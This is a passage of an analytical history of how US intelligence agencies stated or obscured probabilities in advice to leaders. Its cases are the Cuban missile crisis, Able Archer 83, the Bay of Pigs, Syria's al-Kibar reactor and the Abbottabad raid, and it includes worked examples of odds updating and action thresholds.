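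Smith also objects to Kent's explanation that his office "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent's analysts had tried to see the world as Soviet leaders saw it, but they imagined a leader who reasoned like a Western-style rational actor. Kent guessed afterward that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening. Smith cites historical research that suggests instead that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, feared that it would invade Cuba, and expected the missiles to prevent an invasion once they were operational.

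If so, conclusion A was largely right about the purpose of the buildup but wrong about the means the Soviets would use to achieve it. Kent admitted that his office had not gone on to argue that they might use long-range missiles to strengthen the same deterrent.

Zegart puts more weight on organizations than on individual reasoning. SNIE 85-3-62 was the fourth estimate in nine months to play down a Soviet military threat from Cuba. In January the agencies had called Soviet bases there "unlikely for some time to come", and in August they had thought it unlikely that Soviet combat units would be stationed on the island. Even as the evidence changed, it was easier for the agencies to repeat their earlier judgment than to revise it, because a revision required each of them to abandon something it had already approved, weeks before a congressional election in which Cuba was an issue.

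The historian Raymond Garthoff is more favorable, writing that "Intelligence did do its job" because the agencies found the missiles before they were ready to fire. Zegart replies that the agencies succeeded in detecting the missiles but had still failed to warn. Garthoff is right that the discovery gave Kennedy time to act. But before such a discovery, a leader depends on the stated odds, and on that point the estimate served Kennedy badly.

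### When the unlikely happens

Advisers who call an event unlikely are not necessarily mistaken if it happens. If the agencies meant a 30 percent chance, the arrival of the missiles would be weak evidence against them, and their Brier score would be 0.49. An estimate of 2 percent would make the arrival fifteen times as surprising and raise the score to 0.96. Because the agencies gave no figure, nobody can say how wrong they were.

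Several of their reasons, however, were unsound regardless of the outcome. The agencies argued that the Soviets had never installed such missiles even in their East European satellites. According to Zegart, the Soviets had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, and by January 1961 an American working group had concluded that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have gone there. The drafters in 1962 either did not know of this or disregarded it. Kennedy repeated this doubtful premise as fact on 22 October, when he told his advisers that the Soviets had never before moved such weapons outside their own territory.

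The agencies also expected a missile base to require a "conspicuously larger number of Soviet personnel". They counted about 4,000 Soviet military personnel in Cuba, but the true figure was 41,900, so the sign they were waiting for was already there, undetected. They had stated the number of troops as a fact, though it was an estimate that deserved low confidence.

Lehman found a third weakness, which the agencies could have noticed at the time. They still expected the Cuban program to move as slowly as military aid programs like those for Egypt and Iraq, despite good evidence that it was moving much faster. In August the Soviets had also let their own crews take six submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Dutch. The patrols were far less risky than the Soviet moves in Cuba, but they weakened the argument that relied on Soviet caution. The better criticism of the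 estimate is therefore that its support was weak and its readers had no way to tell.

### Would a number have helped?

Including a probability in the estimate might have made little difference. Lehman found no evidence that anyone used the estimate to argue against reconnaissance flights, which officials had restricted on 10 September, nine days before the agencies approved the estimate. He also calculated that missile equipment at San Cristóbal could not have been photographed before 17 September. Even a perfect warning on 19 September could have brought the discovery forward by less than four weeks, and clouds would probably have prevented photography for much of that time. McCone later told Kennedy that the delay had not been critical, because earlier photographs would not have been convincing enough to win allied support for serious action.

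A numerical probability could have mattered most between 19 September and 9 October, while the U-2s were still avoiding the SA-2 sites. Officials had to weigh the risk of losing a plane against the harm of finding missiles too late. Suppose they thought late discovery would be 50 times as bad as the expected harm from a flight. The threshold for flying would then be a 2 percent chance of missiles, so either a 10 or a 25 percent chance would have justified the flight. If late discovery was only five times as bad, the threshold would be 20 percent, and officials should have flown at 25 percent but not at 10. They could not make this comparison using the phrase "incompatible with Soviet policy". Given the stakes, the lower threshold seems closer to the truth, so even a 10 percent chance should have been enough.

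The effect on planning is harder to judge. On 23 August Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the possibility of medium-range missiles in Cuba, and a paper of 31 August described nuclear missiles there as a very significant military threat. But in September they were also expecting trouble over Berlin, and they might have put off planning for a 10 percent danger. A stated 25 percent would have been harder to put aside and might have led them to work through their options before the photographs arrived. Zegart notes that, judging by the transcripts of the crisis meetings, Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if he had been forced to decide on the first day instead of the seventh.

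The estimate did affect people lower down. Lehman observed that the analysts who handled daily reports did not know that the president had taken the missile danger seriously in August. They knew only the estimate that a missile base was most improbable. A probability of 25 percent would have given them a reason to treat the first convoy report as urgent.

### When to reopen an estimate

Despite the convoy reports, nobody revised the estimate before 14 October. Kent wrote that his office would reopen an estimate only if the subject was of considerable current importance and firm new evidence showed a significant departure from the earlier judgment. It would not normally recall an estimate to change "probably" to "almost certainly", or to adjust a quantity by a few percentage points. Without such rules, he wrote, the office would have to reopen its estimates almost daily.

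The rules suited the way the office worked. It produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and each major one went through at least eight stages of drafting and review. SNIE 85-3-62 took three weeks from formal request to approval. Estimates on long-term subjects, such as the size of the Soviet bomber force, would have gained little from constant small corrections, and officials would soon have stopped reading them.

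In a crisis, though, a small change in wording can mean a large change in danger. In Kent's vocabulary, "probably" meant about 75 percent and "almost certainly" about 93. If the agencies move from "almost certainly no missiles" to "probably no missiles", the estimated chance of missiles rises from about 7 percent to about 25. The agencies still think missiles are unlikely, but the estimated chance has more than tripled and may now be high enough for the leader to act.

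The evidence behind such a change doesn't have to be firm. Suppose an analyst begins at 7 percent and receives two matching convoy reports that, together, are five times as likely if there are missiles as if there are not. The odds rise from 7:93 to 35:93, a probability of about 27 percent. The analyst should still think there are probably no missiles, and under Kent's rules that would hardly have justified a new estimate.

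Kent doubted that revising the estimate in early October would have made much difference. He thought a revision would at most have softened "highly unlikely" and mentioned a new uncertainty, which would not have "galvanized" the government into "crash action". But the government needed only one flight over San Cristóbal at that point, and a softer judgment might have been enough to get it approved sooner.

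He also argued that the new reports did not need an estimate to reach officials, because the CIA's daily publications carried about ten thousand such items a year. But the publications didn't carry these reports. Lehman found that the analysts had orders not to publish anything about missile bases until photo-interpreters had checked it. Later the agency chiefs, fearing leaks, also barred intelligence publications from carrying items on offensive weapons without their approval. The analysts asked for photographs but could not report their suspicion, and they didn't know that the planned flights would avoid the area. Lehman thought that without the ban, Kennedy might have learned of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal about a week earlier.

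An adviser can keep Kent's slow, careful estimate and still tell a leader when the odds change. A dated line giving the new probability, the old one and the reason for the change would not have to go through eight stages. The agencies worked faster during the crisis, issuing one special estimate on 19 October and another on 20 October.

### The thirteen days

From 16 to 28 October, Kennedy met with a small group of advisers that became known as the Executive Committee. Photographs now gave them much better evidence than Kent's office had in September, but only about things a camera could capture.

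They heard most about missile readiness. An October report on the missile threat, in State Department records (1962), describes a newly found launch site north of Santa Clara that could have the essentials for operation "within one month". A leader can use such an estimate to judge how long it may be safe to wait. On 23, 24 and 25 October McCone reported that construction was continuing without a pause. On 27 October he told the committee that five of the six medium-range missile sites appeared fully operational.

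They learned much less about warheads. On 29 October, a day after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the CIA still had not identified any nuclear weapons or missile nose cones in Cuba, though it had found storage bunkers under construction at the launch sites. Its analysts wrote that any warheads were probably in an undiscovered facility between the port of Mariel and the sites. This was a fair account of what they had seen, but it did not estimate the probability that warheads were present. A leader considering an air strike would have wanted that estimate, because a missile that survived the attack would be far more dangerous with a warhead.

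The analysts handled the number of missiles better. For each site, they listed the equipment they had seen in one column and what they inferred from the usual equipment of Soviet units in another. For the medium-range sites they had seen 33 missiles and inferred 48. The Soviets later put the total at 42. Readers could tell how much came from photographs and how much from reasoning. The September estimate had obscured that distinction by giving the number of troops as a fact.

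The troop numbers remained badly wrong. A month after the crisis, the CIA thought the Soviet armored combat groups in Cuba might have 6,000 to 10,000 men. The United States did not learn the full size of the Soviet force for another 25 years.

The advisers also did not know that the Soviet forces had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against troops and ships. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, says the main intelligence failures of the crisis included missing these weapons, the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and the size of the Soviet force. He concludes that the agencies' errors would have been "devastating" to American forces if they had invaded, as military leaders strongly urged from the beginning. On 27 October, one Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while the US Navy was dropping depth charges around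 the submarine, but another officer persuaded him to wait.

The advisers could not have warned of a danger they didn't know about, but they could have said that they had found no warheads, that they did not know where to look, and that an invasion force might therefore meet nuclear weapons. Even with low confidence, that judgment would have been directly relevant to the choice between a blockade and an invasion.

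### Capability and intent

Photo-interpreters were more careful about the limits of their evidence in their report on the low-level photographs of 27 October. They believed that all 24 medium-range launchers were now fully operational, but stated at the start of the report that they had not tried to estimate whether the Soviets intended to attack the United States. A photograph can show a launcher with its fuel trucks and generators in place, but not its crew's orders.

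They did write about intent where the photographs bore on it. The construction gave them more evidence that the Soviets meant to have a bunker for nuclear warheads at each launch site. They also reported finding no new missile sites, but added that no plane had taken high-altitude photographs suitable for a search since 23 October. A leader could see from this that "no new sites" was a weaker finding than it sounded.

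The agencies were less careful in judging Soviet intentions. CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* (1962), which they issued on 19 October, begins by asserting that a major Soviet aim was to show that "the world balance of forces" had moved so far toward Moscow that the United States could no longer keep Soviet power out of its own hemisphere. A month earlier, the agencies had said that the main purpose was to protect Castro. Both motives could have been at work, but the agencies gave no odds on either, and they stated the later judgment even more flatly than the earlier one. If the research that Smith cites is right, protecting Cuba was the more important motive, and the agencies may have replaced one overconfident judgment with another.

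### Kennedy's odds of war

The best-known probability from the crisis comes from Kennedy himself, not from an intelligence report. Theodore Sorensen, his special counsel, wrote in the 1965 biography *Kennedy* that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy was therefore recalling how the danger had seemed, after the crisis had ended peacefully, and Sorensen published the figure after Kennedy's death.

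The figure is ambiguous. "War" could mean fighting in Cuba, a Soviet move against Berlin or a nuclear exchange, and Kennedy might have been thinking of the whole crisis or of its worst day. He also didn't know about the tactical nuclear weapons, which made an invasion more dangerous than he realized.

The peaceful outcome does not show that he was wrong, and the range conveys how grave he thought the situation was. If three separate crises each carried a one in three chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them without war would be about 30 percent, or about 12 percent at even odds.

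Kennedy's own decisions also affected the odds of war. He could invade, continue the blockade, or offer to remove American missiles from Turkey, as he secretly did. Each choice carried its own chance of war, so his single figure for the whole crisis could not help him choose among them. He would have needed his advisers to estimate the chance of war under each option.

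## Able Archer 83: a small chance of war reported as no danger

In November 1983, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed for war during a NATO exercise, and hardly anyone in Washington noticed. Six months later, the US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Historians and former officials still disagree about whether the agencies were right.

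Able Archer 83 was an annual rehearsal of the steps NATO would take to release nuclear weapons. Headquarters exchanged messages about an imaginary war. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes a scenario in which fighting between proxies in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and a Soviet offensive then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

In a March 1984 report quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) on the exercise, British officials listed what was new in 1983. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun at general alert, but this one used messages to move the forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several alert phases to general alert. Some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"*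 (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

The exercise came at a tense moment. The Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and the United States had just invaded Grenada. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had been telling its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, under a program called RYaN, the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

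### The alert and the advice

The Soviet alert began on the evening of 2 November. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany staffed their command posts around the clock and had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. The board found that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviets suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. About a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures. But US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilization, and the alert was over by 11 November.

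On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, read a report of the alert in East Germany. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether he should raise the readiness of his own forces. Perroots replied that he would watch the situation carefully but did not have enough evidence to justify a real alert, and Minter did not order one.

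Perroots described the episode in a January 1989 memo, which appears in a second State Department *Editorial Note* (2021). Much of the important evidence reached him only after he had given his advice.

| When US intelligence had the evidence | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 4 November 1983 | Fighter-bombers in East Germany were on heightened alert, some of them armed |
| About 9 November | Photographs showed fully armed fighters on air defense alert in East Germany, a week after the alert began |
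| 2 December | The Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" |
| Autumn 1985 | KGB analysts had predicted that a Western attack would begin from a NATO alert level called State Orange |

NATO was simulating State Orange when Perroots spoke to Minter. Perroots later wrote that the reports from East Germany and Poland together made "a much more ominous picture", and that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

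Raising the American alert would have been sensible if the Soviets were planning to attack, but dangerous if they were afraid that NATO was about to attack them. Armed aircraft on a runway were consistent with either motive, so Perroots needed an estimate of Soviet motives, but nobody in Washington had written one. The board concluded that he and his colleagues had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots worried that another officer in the same position might recommend an alert.

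### How Gordievsky's warning reached Washington

Leaders in Washington heard little about the alert at the time. The State Department's historians found an item in a daily intelligence summary of 10 November but nothing in President Reagan's daily briefs. The issue came back to Washington through Britain.

Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer in the KGB's London station, was secretly working for British intelligence. He reported that Moscow had told its officers to look for signs of an American first strike. By March 1984 the British had shared a written assessment with Washington. The board found that it was not well received there. The British ambassador then raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, the third-ranking official at the State Department. The official who briefed Eagleburger told the board that his skeptical account was meant to "discourage the British". The ambassador had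 not been entirely clear about the events, and some Americans suspected that London only wanted Reagan to soften his rhetoric and delay the new missiles.

Gordievsky was a good source on what the KGB was asking for but a weaker one on what Soviet leaders believed. According to Perroots, he knew nothing about the air alert and never believed that NATO would attack. He thought RYaN might be partly a ploy in Soviet internal politics. His station ignored Moscow's requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious, then sent reports that may have fed the alarm.

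British concern led the US agencies to make a formal estimate. In *The 1983 War Scare*, Jones (2013) published a State Department memo confirming this, along with a version of the estimate prepared for Britain and other NATO allies. Officials had removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it, as well as the admission that the agencies knew too little about how the Soviets interpreted American exercises. The allies, whose forces had taken part in Able Archer, therefore received the estimate's denial with no mention of the exercise that had prompted it. Jones suggests that this may partly explain why senior NATO participants later remembered no war scare.

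### Doubts behind a flat denial

American leaders received the full text of the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (SNIE 11-10-84, 1984). Its main author was Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. In the key judgments at the front, the agencies wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". Their reasons were that Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared for war and Soviet diplomats had not sounded afraid. The agencies thought the talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit US policies and encourage peace movements abroad.

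The agencies added to the key judgments that they were somewhat uncertain about how Soviet leaders saw the United States and made decisions. Further inside, in paragraph 10, they called it "conceivable" that the war talk reflected a genuine worry about an attack in the near future. In paragraph 27 they saw "a very low probability" that top Soviet leaders were seriously worried about the imminent outbreak of nuclear war. In the last paragraph they admitted they had inadequate information about the leaders' state of mind and how the Soviets had read Western exercises, yet said they were "confident".

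If "very low" meant 5 percent, paragraph 27 described a one in twenty chance that the rulers of a nuclear power were seriously worried about imminent nuclear war. Someone who read only the key judgments could have thought that chance was zero.

The agencies also reasoned that Moscow had put only selected air units on alert, so it could not have expected an attack. The strength of this argument depends on what frightened leaders would do. Suppose an analyst begins with a 20 percent chance that Soviet leaders were afraid. If frightened leaders would mobilize openly nine times out of ten, and leaders who were not afraid never would, the lack of an open mobilization cuts that chance to about 2 percent. If frightened leaders would mobilize openly only half the time, for fear of provoking the attack, the chance falls only to about 11 percent.

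Some intelligence officials told the board that the West could have been watching such careful preparations. The board also found signs that when analysts had no information about a unit, they had assumed its readiness had not changed.

### The director's memo

In June 1984, a month after the estimate, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memo with a different view. His warning staff had collected what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviets had kept military trucks at home instead of sending them to help with the harvest, delayed troop rotation and called up more reservists. Casey argued that because these measures were expensive, unlike bluster, the fear behind them was more likely to be real.

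The next day Ermarth and a colleague sent Casey proposed talking points, in which he would explain that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger and that the estimate remained the agencies' best judgment. In August the agencies repeated the denial almost word for word in a second estimate. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft too categorical, but the rules didn't allow him to comment in the estimate, so he wrote to its drafter instead. As with SNIE 85-3-62, a leader could not have learned from the estimate that the CIA's director saw more danger than his agencies did.

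Reagan did learn of the disagreement, but through Casey's memo. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president called the events "really scary". Five days before the memo, Reagan had written in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

Reagan considered the possibility of Soviet fear, which the agencies had dismissed, but it is less clear whether this changed his policy. In 1988 McFarlane told a CIA interviewer that Reagan had long planned to rebuild American strength first and turn to diplomacy in his second term, and that reports of Soviet fear had not caused the shift. Decades later, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, McFarlane was among the officials who believed that the possibility of such fear had helped persuade Reagan to pursue diplomacy more actively.

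### The board's verdict

Perroots spent the six months after the exercise raising the subject with other intelligence officers. When he retired in 1989, he sent his memo to the president's board, among others. The board spent about a year reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials for its review. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year effort to have it declassified.

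The board had evidence that was unavailable when the 1984 estimates were written. Gordievsky had escaped to Britain in 1985 and brought a much fuller account, with KGB documents. Later sources described a Soviet computer model that weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors and by 1984 rated Soviet power at only 45 percent of American power. In 1988 the agencies had accepted that RYaN arose from "high-level political concern", but they put this in a tightly restricted annex not meant for policymakers.

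The board believed the fear had been real, and it found that the 1984 evidence had not supported "such categoric conclusions" even without the later reports. It wrote that the president had therefore received assessments that understated the risks. The board said the United States may have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, but it did not claim that war had been likely. It had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

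The board mainly criticized the agencies' method. It said they should have set out the three main explanations of Soviet behavior: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin and genuine fear. For each, they should have given a rough probability, such as "two to one", and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely than fear. But if the fear was genuine and Washington dismissed it, a provocative exercise could have increased the risk of war. Taking the fear seriously would have done much less harm, even if it was not genuine.

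This is the reasoning behind an action threshold. But the board did not quite follow its own advice, because its executive summary gives no odds for its conclusion that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid.

### The dispute over how close war was

Ermarth defended his work after the board's report became public. He told The Week that it was easy to second-guess the CIA in hindsight, and that saying the world had moved closer to actual conflict far overstated the case. He was right about hindsight, since the board admitted that some of its confidence came from later information. But that point does not answer the charge that the estimate was too certain for the evidence its authors had at the time.

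Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1983, later judged that playing down Soviet fears had been a major intelligence failure. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, a private group that publishes secret government records. Gates conceded that they might not have expected a NATO attack in November 1983, but he thought they had seen the situation as very dangerous.

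That view fits the estimate's literal wording. Ermarth and his colleagues wrote elsewhere that Moscow was seriously concerned about the longer-term American arms buildup, and they had denied only that Soviet leaders saw an *imminent* danger. A hurried leader could easily miss the importance of that word and conclude that the Soviets were not afraid at all.

Some historians doubt that there was a war scare. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched Able Archer calmly. This weakens the popular story that spies' reports almost led Moscow to launch its missiles. But the air alert did not depend on RYaN, and Miles has to explain why Soviet commanders would arm aircraft for an exercise that didn't worry them. They may have been taking a routine precaution on a larger scale than usual.

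Another historian, Gordon Barrass, found the events "less frightening than many have claimed". Jones (2017) replied in *War Scare*, a letter to the journal *Survival*, pointing out that many of the Soviet measures were still blacked out in the board's report and that the most comprehensive British assessment was still secret. Both are good reasons for caution, but the withheld material could make the danger look either smaller or larger.

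The State Department's historians were more cautious in 2021. They accepted that the Soviet military had reacted differently than in previous years, but found it unclear whether the cause was the general tension, propaganda or a real belief that NATO was about to strike.

Since then, one of the main public sources has become harder to find. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's memo to the National Security Archive, although the State Department had already published it. The department then reissued its volume without the Able Archer records. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reprints them and calls this the first known removal of its kind in the series. The Archive says its records show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared they were vulnerable to a preemptive strike. That supports Gates's view, but it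 does not establish that they expected an attack that week.

### What a small chance would have been worth

A skeptic might think there was a 2 percent chance that Soviet leaders seriously suspected Able Archer of hiding an attack, while a more worried adviser might put it at 20 percent. Suppose both think such a suspicion would have led to nuclear war one time in fifty, perhaps because of an accident or an American alert. The skeptic's chance of war is then 1 in 2,500, and the other adviser's is 1 in 250. Both could truthfully tell a leader that war was very unlikely.

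As an easy precaution, Perroots suggested moving the annual exercise away from 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, because a holiday makes it hard to notice that an air force has stopped flying for another reason. If the move removed only a tenth of the danger, it would have a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing a nuclear war, by the skeptic's figures. Nuclear war is surely more than 25,000 times as bad as changing a date, so the skeptic should support the move too.

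The leader needs an estimate that shows this choice. Ermarth's could have read: "We think it very unlikely, perhaps a 5 percent chance, that Soviet leaders fear an imminent attack. Informed officials put the chance much higher, and we know little about how Moscow saw our exercise." This would have conveyed the range of reasonable opinion and let Ermarth keep his main judgment. It would have been useful even if he was right about Soviet fear, because he was not certain and the possible harm was enormous.

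Nobody knows the true probability of war. Perroots wrote in 1989 that it was uncertain how close to war they had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all". The peaceful outcome is almost no evidence either way, because peace was more than 99 percent likely on either imagined adviser's figures. Perroots may have prevented a disaster by advising against an alert, or his advice may have made no difference. The estimate came too late to affect the 1983 exercise, and the available records don't show that franker wording would have changed a later decision.

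## Four other decisions: a fair chance, low confidence, split odds and a worst case

The US agencies left most of their doubt out of the main conclusions of their estimates on Cuba in 1962 and on Soviet fears in 1984. In four other decisions, advisers did express doubt to leaders, each time in a different form. Kennedy received a vague phrase in 1961, Bush a confidence label in 2007, Obama a set of conflicting percentages in 2011, and British ministers a worst-case scenario in 2020.

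### The Bay of Pigs and the word "fair"

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess the plan. They replied on 3 February in a *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, later published in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Despite the plan's shortcomings, they wrote, "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success".

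The Chiefs had privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, according to Friedman and colleagues, who draw on Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, said he and his colleagues had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable, and he later resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures, and he considered the misreading of "fair" one of the key misunderstandings of the project.

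The rest of the memo helps explain Kennedy's reading. The Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success. They thought the parachute landing should succeed because the Cubans were very unlikely to oppose it, and that the sea landing should succeed even against light opposition. But Castro had an army of 32,000 and at least 200,000 militia, and the Chiefs expected the Cuban army to crush the beachhead eventually unless there was a sizable popular uprising or the exiles received substantial reinforcements. They also warned that they were judging the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports.

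Ultimate success therefore required a successful landing followed by a large enough uprising or reinforcement. If the Chiefs had given the landing a 75 percent chance, and the uprising or reinforcement a 40 percent chance once the exiles were ashore, the overall chance would have been 30 percent. Both estimates are invented, but Kennedy would have seen from real ones that the main doubt was about how Cubans would respond, which the Chiefs were poorly placed to judge.

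Nobody seems to have given Kennedy the second figure. After the invasion, he asked General Maxwell Taylor to investigate what had gone wrong. *Memorandum for the Record*, the minutes of one meeting of Taylor's group, quotes a witness, probably the CIA's chief planner Richard Bissell, who did not believe that anyone had given a numerical estimate of the potential for resistance in Cuba. He then produced a paper from March that counted 2,500 to 3,000 active opponents of Castro and 20,000 potential supporters of an invasion, but such counts do not measure how likely people are to rise up.

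The plan also changed after the Chiefs had assessed it. Their memo was about a landing near the town of Trinidad, where defeated exiles could escape into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 11 March Kennedy asked for a plan in which American help would be less obvious, and four days later the CIA proposed landing at the Bay of Pigs, on a remote, swampy stretch of coast about 100 miles to the west. According to the *Summary of Print Volume X*, an overview in the same State Department series, the Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but preferred Trinidad, and noted that the new site's remoteness might limit local support.

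The Chiefs spent about an hour on the alternatives. A witness told Taylor's group that he did not think anyone had presented the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad when Kennedy approved the revised plan on 16 March. If the move away from Trinidad had cut the chance of a sufficient uprising or reinforcement from 40 to 20 percent, the overall chance of success would have fallen from 30 to 15 percent. If the February memo had included a figure, the obvious question for Kennedy to ask in March would have been whether it still held.

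Other advisers were more encouraging. In a memo that the A-Mark Foundation quotes, Bissell gave the exiles "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war. A reader could not tell from this how likely he thought each outcome was. On 13 April Colonel Jack Hawkins, the exiles' main American military adviser, cabled that he shared their leaders' confidence, and this largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

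The invasion began on 17 April and collapsed within three days. Kennedy had called off a second air strike on Castro's airfields, and Castro's surviving planes sank two of the exiles' ships, with much of their ammunition. Taylor's group found that the Chiefs had given the impression of approving the final plan despite their reservations. An internal CIA survey was harsher on the agency. *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18* lists the survey's charges, including a failure "to appraise the chances of success realistically".

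A figure of 30 percent might not have stopped Kennedy. He was eager to see Castro fall and feared the embarrassment of disbanding the exile force. He also seems to have believed that the men could become guerrillas if the landing failed, which would have made a low chance of success easier to accept. Bissell had told him on 29 March that the whole force would instead have to be withdrawn from the Bay of Pigs, yet Taylor's group found that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced the decision. With a number, Kennedy would at least have known that the Chiefs expected the plan to fail.

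### Al-Kibar: almost certain, with low confidence

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. In his memoir, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Hayden recalls telling Bush that the reactor was "of course" part of a Syrian weapons program. But he could give Bush that judgment only "with low confidence", because the CIA could not find the program's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel or work on a weapon.

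Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and that low confidence made a strike very difficult to justify. He decided not to attack. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September.

Bush does not seem to have taken "low confidence" to mean the reactor was probably harmless. Hayden had told him in plain words that the analysts were almost certain, then explained what was missing. Of the three parts of confidence, only the reliability of the evidence was weak. If Hayden had given only the label, Bush could easily have concluded that the CIA doubted the reactor's purpose.

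The label also did not convey what the missing plants meant for how soon Syria could have a bomb. A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel, and a country must extract the plutonium before using it in a bomb. If Syria had no reprocessing plant to do this, it was not close to a bomb, however certain the CIA was about its aims. Bush wanted to know whether the threat was imminent, so the most useful sentence would have been something like: "We are almost sure that this reactor is for weapons, but we have found no plant to extract the plutonium, and so no sign that a bomb is near."

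The agencies had been much less careful in 2002, when they judged in an estimate that all key aspects of Iraq's offensive biological weapons program were active. Inspectors found no such program after the 2003 invasion. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

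### Abbottabad: one house and many numbers

Morell brought that lesson to the search for Osama bin Laden. By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a tall man sometimes walked in the yard but never left. Nobody had seen his face clearly. Advisers gave President Barack Obama different odds that the man was bin Laden. *The Finish* (2012), by the journalist Mark Bowden, reports that the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95 percent, most of the others at about 80, Morell at 60, and a few people at 40 or even 30.

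Obama asked Morell why the figures were so far apart. Morell said everyone had the same evidence and the difference came from experience. The counterterrorism analysts had spent years breaking up al-Qaeda plots and trusted their own judgment. People who had worked on Iraq were warier. Morell told the president that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

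Obama concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty. He later complained to Bowden that the percentages had "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him more useful information. On 29 April he approved a helicopter raid, and early on 2 May, Pakistani time, American commandos found bin Laden in the house and killed him.

Calling the odds a coin toss ignored information, because nearly all the estimates were above 50 percent. If one adviser had said 95 percent, one 80, one 60 and one 40, the average would have been about 69, and the real average was probably higher because most people were near 80. Obama was entitled to discount his advisers' judgment, especially after Iraq, but a wide spread of estimates around 70 percent is not a reason to lower the odds to 50.

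The right way to combine the figures depends on why they differ, so Obama was right to ask Morell why they did. Suppose two advisers start from even odds, and each then finds separate evidence that raises the chance to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If both have seen the same evidence, their agreement adds much less, and the answer stays near 80 percent. According to Morell, the advisers on Abbottabad had the same evidence, so a figure near their average was a reasonable estimate.

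Rounding down to 50 percent did no harm because Obama was willing to act at even odds. He may even have used the figure as a test, since a raid worth the risk at 50 percent was also worth it at 70. But rounding down would mislead a leader who needed odds somewhere between 50 and 70 percent to act. Suppose that raiding the wrong house would do 3 units of harm and finding bin Laden would do 2 units of good. The raid would then be worthwhile only above 60 percent, so a leader would order it on hearing "about 70" but not on hearing "a coin toss".

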